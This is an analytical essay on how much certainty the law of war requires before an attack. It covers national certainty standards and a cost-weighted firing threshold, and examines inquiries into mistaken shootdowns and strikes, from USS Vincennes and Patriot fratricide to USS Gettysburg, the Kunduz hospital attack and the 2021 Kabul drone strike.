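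A feasibility standard leaves a gap, because what is feasible depends partly on the staff and sensors a force has chosen to pay for. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers and abolished "civilian environment teams" that had worked to limit civilian harm. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported in August that US forces had killed hundreds of non-combatants since the Pentagon gutted its civilian-protection programme, and that the backlash might lead to the programme being partly restored. The timing does not prove that the cuts caused those deaths, but a headquarters with fewer staff can check targets less thoroughly and could still argue that it did everything feasible. Some lawyers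 answer that states must also improve their ability to gather information, in line with their resources.

### How much doubt is too much

None of the three articles gives a percentage. States and experts have filled the gap in different ways, which Sari collects:

| Source | How sure an attacker must be |
|---|---|
| Red Cross commentary on the protocol | Even slight doubt means seeking more information |
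| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty that the target is a military objective |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief, and not mere speculation |

Norway's standard is the easiest to put into numbers, since "more likely than not" means a probability above 0.5. The others are harder to rank, because a British officer and a French one might reach the same decision on the same evidence but describe it differently. Many lawyers reject the Red Cross wording as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete.

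In July 2023, the United States revised its Law of War Manual, the Pentagon's legal guide for the armed forces. The manual had denied that customary international law contained any presumption of civilian status. It now states that commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, announced the revision in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* and called the presumption a legal duty. She also announced a new section on verifying targets and stressed that the law still lets commanders decide quickly and in good faith.

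Nasu and Watts think the revision went too far. The protocol requires an attacker to treat someone as a civilian only in cases of doubt, while the revised manual presumes civilian status in every case. They worry that soldiers will hesitate and that critics will find it easier to accuse them of unlawful killing. The older manual had also warned that an enemy might exploit such a presumption by hiding among civilians.

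In *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, published in Articles of War, a lawyer argues that because some doubt almost always exists, a legal adviser must now tell a commander to presume that the target is a civilian, but cannot say how much certainty would overcome the presumption. The article's second part disputes a claim by Michael Meier, an Army adviser on the law of war, that the presumption already reflected American practice.

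That complaint seems right, because a presumption does not set how sure an attacker must be. It still has some value, because an attacker with no evidence either way must now hold fire.

American policy has sometimes been more specific than the manual. The rules issued to US ground troops for the 2003 invasion of Iraq required positive identification, defined as "a reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military one. France defines the term similarly. Positive identification here means a level of confidence, but in air defence doctrine it means a kind of evidence, so a ground commander and a missile battery commander could both report it and mean different things.

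In 2013, President Obama set a higher standard for strikes on terrorism suspects outside areas of active hostilities, requiring near certainty both that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. These are separate findings, since an analyst may be sure that the right man is in a house but not know who else is inside. Neither "reasonable certainty" nor "near certainty" has an official percentage. Both standards were policy, and later presidents could rewrite the rules for such strikes without changing the law of war.

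### A fixed minimum or a standard that varies with the stakes

Lawyers disagree about whether the law should require the same minimum confidence for every attack. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, criticise the habit of looking for a single point at which an attacker is "certain enough". Sari also calls the search for a fixed threshold misconceived. On this view, the confidence required depends on what the attack would achieve and how much harm a mistake would do.

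The threshold formula shows the appeal of this view. Suppose a drone crew is 70 percent sure that one lorry is carrying a missile that will hit a crowded barracks within minutes, and equally sure that another is carrying spare tyres for the enemy's army. Waiting is much more dangerous in the first case, and a rule that treated the two lorries alike would not account for that.

The formula becomes a problem when *M* is much larger than *F*. If missing an attacker is judged four times as bad as killing a civilian, the formula allows an attack on someone who is 75 percent likely to be a civilian. The law of war permits attackers to weigh military advantage against incidental harm to bystanders, but it flatly forbids them to make civilians the target. A threshold set only by comparing *M* and *F* would extend that weighing to the choice of target. The attacker also estimates both values, and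 frightened or ambitious officers can convince themselves that *M* is very large.

A minimum level of certainty prevents this, but it can also forbid an attack that would save soldiers' lives. The legal writer Bill Boothby, whom Nasu and Watts quote, argues that an object's dubious character may be enough to justify attacking it when the alternative is to suffer a surprise attack. If the object were only 40 percent likely to be military, a strict minimum of 50 percent would forbid attacking it, no matter how many soldiers the surprise attack might kill.

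Norway's military manual combines the two approaches. The target must be more likely than not to be lawful, and the attacker must also weigh the remaining doubt against the importance of the attack and the consequences of not carrying it out. In terms of the formula, the threshold is 0.5 or *F* / (*F* + *M*), whichever is higher. When *F* is nine times *M*, the 0.5 minimum makes no difference because the threshold is already 0.9. When *M* is four times *F*, the minimum raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5.

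A minimum certainty of 0.5 therefore matters only when the attacker thinks that missing an enemy would be worse than killing a civilian. Those cases are the strongest argument for a minimum, because the attacker believes the person in the sights is probably a civilian and wants to fire anyway. Self-defence may still justify force if the person is behaving like an attacker.

Even a clear minimum level of certainty can be hard to apply to test results. Law professor Charles Trumbull, in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025), imagines a drone that correctly identifies 99 percent of enemy armoured vehicles but also mistakes 10 percent of school buses for them. The probability that a given target is an armoured vehicle also depends on how many of each the drone encounters. If it encounters ten armoured vehicles and ten buses, it will pick out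 about ten vehicles and one bus, so roughly 91 percent of its targets will be correct. With ten vehicles and a hundred buses, the figure falls to about 50 percent.

Trumbull suggests flying the drone at night and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where buses usually park. Away from schools, the drone will encounter fewer buses, so its targets are more likely to be armoured vehicles. Flying at night makes a mistake less deadly because the buses will probably be empty. But flying at night does not by itself help the drone tell a bus from an armoured vehicle, and an empty school bus is still a civilian object.

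### Why friendly troops have less legal protection

The articles on doubt protect civilians and civilian objects, so they do not cover a tank crew whose own side mistakes it for the enemy. The duty to verify does not mention the attacker's own troops either, though one could argue that it covers a friendly tank, which is not a military objective because destroying it would bring no military advantage. The certainty standards that states have adopted mainly concern people and objects that might be civilian.

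The acceptable risk of friendly fire is therefore mostly a matter of policy. Commanders set it through the rules of engagement, the identification criteria and the weapons control status. They have strong reasons to be careful, because friendly fire kills their own people and damages trust between units.

This gives a commander more freedom in a mass attack when every unknown contact is a military aircraft of one side or the other. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff remind planners that civilian aircraft, including those of an enemy country, may use an international air corridor until the proper authority closes it and warns pilots. If a contact near such a corridor could be an airliner, a threshold of 0.2 puts civilians at risk as well as the commander's own forces.

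### Whether the threshold makes certainty a matter of permission

Being "sure enough" is partly a matter of permission, because a commander can change the threshold by giving an order. If a contact is 60 percent likely to be hostile and the commander lowers the threshold from 0.9 in the morning to 0.2 in the afternoon, the radar operator becomes sure enough, though only her orders have changed. In air defence, even a report that an aircraft is "hostile" depends on a commander's decision about how much evidence is enough.

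However, the order did not change the 60 percent. One person can decide how much confidence is enough while another reports how much there is. Air defence doctrine already partly separates these roles, since the tactical units that label contacts do not set the criteria. NATO's process for planned strikes separates them further. Sari describes a quality-control stage before validation, much like American target vetting. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) likewise treats intelligence analysis as a distinct contribution to deciding whether a target is lawful.

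For the separation to be useful, the person reporting has to pass on more than a label. A commander who hears only "hostile" knows that the contact met the criteria, but not what risk she would accept by lowering the threshold. She can judge that risk if the report is "no IFF reply, twelve kilometres off the route, heading for the airfield, about 60 percent likely to be hostile". The percentage is useful only if about 60 percent of the contacts given that estimate turn out to be hostile. The main question about a machine's confidence score is whether it meets the same standard.

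A force could test in exercises whether reported confidence is independent of the threshold for engaging by changing the threshold and checking whether the confidence changes too. It should stay the same, but people under threat may not be able to keep it constant. *Avoiding Fratricide* describes training exercises in which air defence gunners who had just come under attack from "hostile" aircraft were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. The crews with the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors, apparently because a jet was already very close before they could fire. In tank exercises, friendly fire became less common as the range shortened and targets became easier to see, then rose sharply at very close range.

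Besides lowering the threshold, the danger in these cases seems to have distorted the crews' judgement of what they were looking at. A headquarters can have different people judge the danger and identify the target. A tank crew's commander may have fixed the rule before the battle, but the crew must make both judgements itself within a few seconds, with nobody else there to check them.

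## What inquiries into air defence shootdowns found

Official inquiries have reconstructed several mistaken shootdowns in detail, one of them almost second by second. It is useful to ask of each what permission the crew had, what they based their identification of the target on, and which check could have stopped the shot. In most cases the crew had permission to fire at what they thought the target was, but they had misidentified it. The Iranian operator who shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 also misidentified the target, and seems to have fired without permission.

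### USS Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser hit the airliner and killed about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the US Department of Defense published his report as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

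The cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, had permission to fire on an attacker. His rules of engagement required him to positively identify an aircraft before declaring it hostile and engaging it, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Orders for the Gulf also stated that the Navy did not intend to "absorb a first attack".

Rogers also asked his superior. About three minutes before firing, his ship mistakenly told the task force headquarters that an Iranian F-14 fighter was approaching, and said that Rogers would engage it at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away. The task force commander agreed, but told Rogers to warn the aircraft first. The commander's approval added no evidence about the target, because his data link was not working and he had no radar picture of his own to check the report against.

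Although he had approval, Rogers held fire at 20 miles because his crew had detected none of the radar signals that a fighter might give off. He decided to fire when the aircraft was about 12 miles away, close to the range at which his defences would become less effective.

Standing instructions required US ships in the Gulf to label every contact coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An operator gave flight 655 this initial label soon after take-off, based only on where the aircraft had come from.

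One operator then told the control room that the aircraft was an F-14, after briefly seeing an IFF reply in Mode II with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Military aircraft can reply in Mode II, while airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III. The operator's console picked up replies only from an area that he had to move by hand. He had placed the area over the runway when he selected the airliner, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply.

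After that, what the crew reported and what the ship recorded moved apart.

| | What the crew reported | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | A Mode II code linked to Iranian F-14s | Only a Mode III code, of the kind airliners use |
| Height | Descending; 7,800 feet in the ship's report afterwards | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet at impact |
| Speed | 445 knots in the ship's report afterwards | About 380 knots |
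| Route | Away from the line that airliners normally kept to | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, a little over three miles from its centre |

One sailor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's altitude about half a minute after the missiles hit it, as it was falling.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, which links its radar to its weapons, had tracked the airliner correctly. That day, its rule for automatically labelling contacts as assumed enemies covered only those flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more, and the airliner was far below both limits. People applied both of the wrong labels, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

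The large screens in front of Rogers could not show a contact's altitude as it changed. The crew had also drawn the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, so an airliner three miles from the line could look as if it had left its route.

Fogarty asked Navy medical specialists why a petty officer had kept reporting that the aircraft was descending while his console showed it climbing. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer had read out the range, which was falling, and others had mistaken it for the altitude.

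The aircraft's behaviour also persuaded the crew, because it kept coming towards them and did not answer their warnings. But the cruiser had moved to within a mile of the centre of the airway, so an airliner on its normal route would also have come towards it. Several warnings went out on a military frequency that airliners do not answer. Others went out on the civilian distress frequency, which the pilot was probably too busy to monitor during the climb, and their wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. An attacking fighter and an ordinary airliner would both have approached in silence, so this evidence did little to tell them apart.

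Recent experience also gave the crew reason to think the aircraft was military. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Crews challenge aircraft that already look suspicious, so these figures do not show how likely an unknown contact was to be military. In one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one air traffic centre in the region.

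Several checks nearly identified the contact as an airliner. A sailor looked for the flight in the airline schedule but did not find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure. One officer jumped up and told Rogers that the contact was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, the captain judged the contact to be no threat, and some of his crew took it for an airliner. The inquiry's timeline shows no message from the Sides telling Rogers this.

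General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that a quick look at his console would have shown the officer who advised Rogers on air threats that the aircraft was climbing. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed and thought the height report probably did not settle the matter. He did not think the F-14 label was critical either, because without it the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. In Crowe's view, Rogers could suspect the aircraft until someone proved otherwise, and no one did.

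Crowe's argument probably goes too far in implying that the default label mattered more than the mistakes that followed. The rules required Rogers to identify an enemy, but in practice the airliner had to show that it was not one. Still, a steady climb and a civilian code would have been evidence against an attack, though not proof that the aircraft was harmless, and Rogers received reports of a descent and a military code instead. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement, which stayed as they were. Crist changed the method of identification by ordering a correction to the instruction that labelled all contacts from Iran as assumed enemies.

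Crowe himself had passed on some of the errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he first told the public that the plane was diving, was flying at more than 500 miles an hour and was outside its air corridor.

### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, the pilots could see their targets and did not think they were under attack.

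The fighter pilots were enforcing a zone closed to Iraqi aircraft and understood that they could shoot one down there once they had identified it. Their permission was less complete than they assumed. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the pilots were supposed to report an unknown aircraft to a command officer aboard a radar plane, who had the authority to stop an engagement. The Air Force's investigation board had concentrated on command and control problems and had not discussed this duty. Officials from the operation told GAO that they saw no reason for the pilots to hurry.

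The pilots based their identification on three things. The helicopters did not give the expected IFF reply, partly because they were using a code meant for flights outside the zone. The lead pilot then flew past and took them for Hinds, a Soviet-built attack helicopter that Iraq operated. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on stub wings, which gave them an outline roughly like a Hind's. The second pilot made his own pass and reported seeing two helicopters. The lead pilot took this as agreement that they were Hinds, but the second pilot had confirmed only their number.

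The radar plane's crew had been in contact with the Black Hawks earlier that morning but did not intervene. The fighter pilots could reasonably have taken the crew's silence as agreement, although nobody on the radar plane had connected the friendly helicopters with the two contacts the fighters were chasing.

Asking the second pilot directly what type of helicopter it was, or calling the command officer, might have exposed the doubt. Either would have taken seconds, and the helicopter was slow, was attacking nobody, and would still have been within reach afterwards. The case also shows that a rule requiring visual identification gives little protection when the observer is moving fast and already expects an enemy.

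### Patriot and the aircraft it classified as missiles

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets. Patriot is a ground-based system that can attack both aircraft and ballistic missiles, and its software classifies contacts by how they fly.

The first jet was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired. Both men in the Tornado died.

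The crew had permission to engage because their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, and they followed those rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command reached the same conclusion and found no negligence by the crew. The British board also listed the rules themselves among the contributory factors, because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

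In this case software produced the wrong label. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

One of the criteria was the lack of an IFF reply. When the crew then queried the contact and got no reply, they may have thought this confirmed the label, although the label already depended partly on the lack of a reply. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit. Patriot's equipment for the encrypted IFF mode was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board did not establish whether the Tornado could have answered in Mode 1.

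The battery also had little outside information. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this autonomous operation, although the battery still had some contact. With a fuller picture of the air traffic, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

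The crew had about a minute to decide, and waiting might have prevented the shootdown, since the board believed that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had covered threats in general, with little on the weapons Iraq had or on how to spot a false alarm. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing according to which Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft "have atrophied".

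Someone could also have caught the fault before the Tornado left for Iraq. Ground crew tested its encrypted IFF successfully before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. The head of RAF Strike Command therefore recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the findings to Parliament, stressed that no single cause was to blame.

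The second jet was a US Navy F/A-18 that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier on 2 April. This time, operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all took the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The three identifications were not independent. The batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so a weakness in one could easily appear in the other, and the command centre was relying on their reports.

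Accounts differ on how permission to fire worked. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command centre believed it had to launch quickly and ordered the battery "to launch status", after which two interceptors launched. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the launchers were in an automatic mode, so making them ready was enough to fire them, and nobody gave a separate order to shoot. If Scharre is right, an order to prepare had the effect of permission to fire, which the doctrinal distinction between commit authority and engagement authority should prevent. NBC News reports that the inquiry found violations of procedure. The summary did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the jet.

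The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Its full report is secret. According to SpaceNews, the board found in its public summary that the system had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. Combat identification had performed poorly, and Patriot could not combine its own radar data with data from other sensors. The board had seen such weaknesses before, and Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled why nobody had properly fixed it.

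The settings favoured firing early and trusting the software, which makes sense against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, but in Iraq the salvos were small and many coalition aircraft were flying.

### USS Gettysburg

More than 20 years later, an American warship again mistook a friendly jet for a missile. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, whose jets were returning from a strike on Houthi forces in Yemen. The cruiser fired two missiles, according to The Washington Times (2025). One F/A-18 was shot down, though both of its crew ejected and survived, and a second was narrowly missed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that the cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

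A captain can defend a ship against an incoming missile without anyone's approval. In its summary, the Navy criticises the captain's judgement but does not dispute his authority. The investigation concluded that his decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at multiple levels could have prevented it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*.

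The crew had some reason to believe the jets were missiles. Houthi forces had just responded to the strike with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, earlier than the crew expected, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The strike group had been in the Red Sea for only a week. But the crew also had good reason to expect friendly jets, since the carrier they were protecting had launched them and was about to recover them.

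Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites an account in which the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average and its secure communications often dropped out. The Navy did not blame the incident on any single fault. When a system fails this often, a missing friendly reply may be due to the ship's own equipment.

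The captain lacked a subordinate willing to contradict him. Air Force Times quotes the finding that he had "low situational awareness" and that his control room team could not help him regain it. The Navy's summary, reprinted by SeaWaves, refers to a lack of "forceful backup", its term for subordinates speaking up until someone deals with the problem. The summary also lists a lack of training and cohesion between the cruiser and the rest of the group as a cause. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier, according to Defense-Aerospace.

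The near miss and the third jet suggest that the crew's picture of the whole sky was wrong, because a single misread signal could explain one mistaken shot but is less likely to explain targeting three friendly jets in a few minutes. A second look at the same picture would not have corrected the error. The crew needed information from outside the ship, such as the carrier's knowledge of where its jets were.

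### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On 8 January 2020, the operator of an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran's main airport, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. The operator apparently had no permission to fire, whereas the American crews had at least arguable permission.

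The final report of Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, published in March 2021, found that the unit's crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign its radar with north, which left an error of about 107 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, but to the operator it seemed to be approaching from a different direction. He tried to report it to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The unit's procedures did not allow an operator to fire if he could not reach the centre and had received no order to do so. He fired anyway, and launched a second missile about half a minute later.

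In June 2021, a forensic team appointed by the Canadian government also concluded that the operator had probably acted on his own, and it found no evidence of a premeditated attack. It put much of the responsibility on senior Iranian officials, who had left the airspace open to airliners and had not controlled their air defences properly. Neither report establishes beyond doubt whether the operator had permission to fire, because the Iranian investigators depended on their own armed forces for information about the military's actions, and the Canadian team had no access to the operator or the launcher.

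On the evidence available, the operator lacked permission to fire and had misidentified the target. The Iranian rule prohibited firing without an order, even when communications failed. It was stricter than American doctrine, under which a battery that has lost all contact may continue to fire under its last orders. The rule should have saved the airliner when the message failed, but it depended on the operator obeying it, and nothing in the launcher stopped him from firing without an order. A lock that required a code from the centre would have stopped him, but it would also have disarmed the unit in a real attack if the enemy cut its communications.

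### The losses of 2026

On 2 March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences brought down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack on the region. US Central Command called it an apparent friendly fire incident and said all six crew members had ejected safely. No findings from a Kuwaiti inquiry appear to be public, so it is unclear who authorised the shots and what the Kuwaitis thought they were shooting at. The loss of three aircraft raises the same suspicion as the Gettysburg case, that one wrong air picture led to several mistakes, but this is a guess until an inquiry reports.

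On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected. Two days later the military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). On this account, no ground battery was involved. The explanation is preliminary and does not cover whether the other crew had permission to engage or what evidence they had about the target.

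The official wording has changed since March from "friendly fire" to "incorrect targeting". Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) kept the older term when it reported Central Command's explanation. The new phrase describes a fault in the attack but, unlike "friendly fire", doesn't indicate who was hit. It could cover a pilot who misidentified a friendly aircraft, a pilot who fired without permission, a missile that locked on to the wrong aircraft, or a mistaken strike on civilians. If the Pentagon adopts it generally, friendly fire will be harder to count from official statements. Neither phrase shows whether the crew was wrong about its permission to fire or about the target's identity.

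### When the defenders hold fire

The opposite error, mistaking an enemy for a friend or a neutral, also kills people. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet but did not regard it as a threat, because Iraq was not fighting the United States. The Iraqi pilot apparently attacked the ship by mistake.

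The Stark's losses influenced what happened on the Vincennes a year later. In his comments on the Fogarty report, Crowe explained that commanders received revised rules of engagement after the attack on the Stark, which stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Fogarty listed the memory of the Stark among the reasons for Rogers's decision. In terms of the threshold formula, the Navy had just learned how much harm a missed attacker could do, and its captains became readier to fire on weak evidence. The revision may well have been right given what the Navy knew, but it increased the danger to airliners, whose pilots had no part in the decision.

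In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a US base in Jordan. Early reports suggested that the defenders had confused it with an American drone returning at about the same time. Later accounts of the military's review indicated instead that they had not detected the drone at all, perhaps because it flew low. If so, a stricter or looser firing threshold would have made no difference, because the defenders never had the chance to identify the drone.

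### What the cases share and where they differ

An identification error is most dangerous when it also moves the target into a category with looser rules, as happened in several of these cases. Firing on an aircraft usually needs approval from above, but self-defence against a missile does not. When Patriot's software labelled the Tornado a missile, the crew could fire without that approval. The Gettysburg's captain was in a similar position once he believed that missiles were coming at his ship. The F-14 label had a weaker effect on the Vincennes. Rogers still asked for approval, but because of the label, his superior thought he was approving an attack on an F-14.

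A second person's agreement was often weaker evidence than it seemed. Rogers's superior agreed with him without seeing any separate data, the second F-15 pilot confirmed the number of helicopters but the leader thought he was confirming their type, and the command centre in Iraq accepted reports from two similar batteries. Each exchange could have made the people involved more confident without making them more likely to be right. A second person is a useful check on identification only if they have different evidence or are prepared to question how the first person interpreted the same evidence.

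People introduced the errors on the Vincennes, whose computer had the right data, and in the F-15s. In the Tornado shootdown, the Patriot software misidentified the aircraft and the crew trusted it. More human control would probably have helped the Patriot crew, provided they had the time and information to use it. The Vincennes crew needed to pay more attention to their computer. We therefore can't conclude from these cases whether a person or a computer should, in general, make the final identification of a contact.

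Time pressure does not fully explain these mistakes either. Rogers had less than four minutes after learning of the contact, and the Patriot crew had about one minute. The F-15 pilots were under no threat and could have waited, but they made a similar mistake.

The official verdicts also varied more than the errors did. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received, while the Navy condemned the Gettysburg's captain, who had also relied on a false picture from his own control room. The Gettysburg was shooting at its own carrier's jets on their way home, which may explain the harsher verdict, but expectations of captains may also have changed. Either way, a finding that a crew followed the rules is not evidence that it had sound reasons for identifying the target as it did.

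These inquiries cannot show how often air defence crews misidentify aircraft, because investigators study the shots that went wrong. They do not investigate when a crew trusts a weak label and happens to be right, or mislabels a friendly jet but does not fire. Some of the faults the inquiries found, such as crowded radio circuits and missing codes, may be just as common on days without an incident.

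Patriot's friendly fire rate in the 2003 war depends on whether shootdowns are divided by engagements or by radar observations. The US Army Research Laboratory gives a rate of 18 percent of engagements, which would fit two shootdowns in 11 engagements. The Defense Science Board put the number of times Patriot radars observed friendly aircraft in the millions, so two shootdowns would be at most two per million observations. The first figure leaves out the friendly aircraft that crews correctly left alone, while the second counts the same aircraft many times and misses every wrong label that did not lead to a shot. To work out the actual error rate in identification, a force would have to record every label its crews and software apply, including those on contacts that nobody fires at, and later check each one against what the contact turned out to be.

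## What inquiries into mistaken ground strikes found

The air defence crews who shot down friendly or civilian aircraft mostly had permission to fire at what they thought they saw. In mistaken ground strikes, the permission has often been part of the error. One aircrew applied an approval for one building to a different building, and a fighter pilot declared self-defence just after a controller had told him to hold fire.

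### The hospital at Kunduz

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz for about half an hour. The AC-130 is a large aircraft that circles its target and fires cannon from its side. Doctors Without Borders, which ran the hospital, counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff.

The intended target was an Afghan intelligence compound that the Taliban had captured, about 400 metres from the hospital. Investigators found that both the aircrew and the American commander on the ground believed the gunship was hitting that compound, according to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016). The commander's special forces team had been fighting alongside Afghan troops for five days, and the investigators listed fatigue and the pace of operations among the causes.

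General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, described the sequence of errors in November 2015. The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early to answer an urgent call, so its crew left without their usual briefing and without the no-strike list, which included the hospital. Some of the aircraft's electronics then failed during the flight, and the crew could not send video or electronic messages to headquarters.

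The crew thought someone had fired a missile at them, and they moved to a wider orbit, where their sensors were less accurate. The ground team had sent coordinates for the compound, but from that distance the sensors pointed to an empty field more than 300 metres from it. The nearest large building was the hospital. The crew asked for a description of the target and heard that it had an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate, which roughly matched the hospital.

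The coordinates led the crew to a field, but the description fitted a building somewhere else, and they relied on the description. When the gunship later returned to its original orbit, the same coordinates pointed to the correct compound, but the crew stayed with the building they had already chosen. The ground commander could not see the target and could not tell that he and the crew were discussing different places. His answers made the crew more confident but contained no information about the building they were targeting.

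The crew's headquarters at Bagram, an air base near Kabul, had one more chance to stop the attack before it began. About a minute before firing, the crew radioed the coordinates of the building they were about to hit. These were the hospital's coordinates, and the headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there checked the coordinates against it. Campbell said the staff also believed that troops on the ground needed immediate protection. Twelve minutes into the attack, the charity told an officer at Bagram that its hospital was under fire. The headquarters and the ground commander took another 17 minutes to recognise the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

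A computer could have checked one pair of coordinates against a list almost instantly. The headquarters seems to have treated the crew's message as notice of an already approved strike. But the message gave different coordinates from those the ground team had sent, so the approval did not cover the building at the new coordinates. A rule that any change of coordinates cancels the approval would have forced someone to check the target again.

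U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. The investigators did not call the attack a war crime because, they wrote, that label "is typically reserved for intentional acts" (quoted in KPBS, 2016). MSF disagreed. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none.

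### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, a missile from an American drone hit the car in Kabul that the strike team had chosen. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US-based aid organisation, and nine members of his family, including seven children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. US forces had intelligence that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would soon attack again and might use a white Toyota Corolla.

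Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike and presented his findings that November. Analysts had watched Ahmadi's Corolla for about eight hours. They saw most things correctly but misinterpreted them.

| What the analysts saw | How they interpreted it | What it probably was |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla at a place linked to ISIS-K | The car in the intelligence warning | An aid worker's car |
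| A man taking a dark bag | A bag like the one used in the airport bombing | A laptop bag |
| Men loading containers into the car | Explosives | Water |
| A second blast after the missile hit | Proof that the car had carried a bomb | Burning fuel or gas |

Said told reporters that the team never found the Corolla that the intelligence had described. Everything it saw afterwards was about the wrong car.

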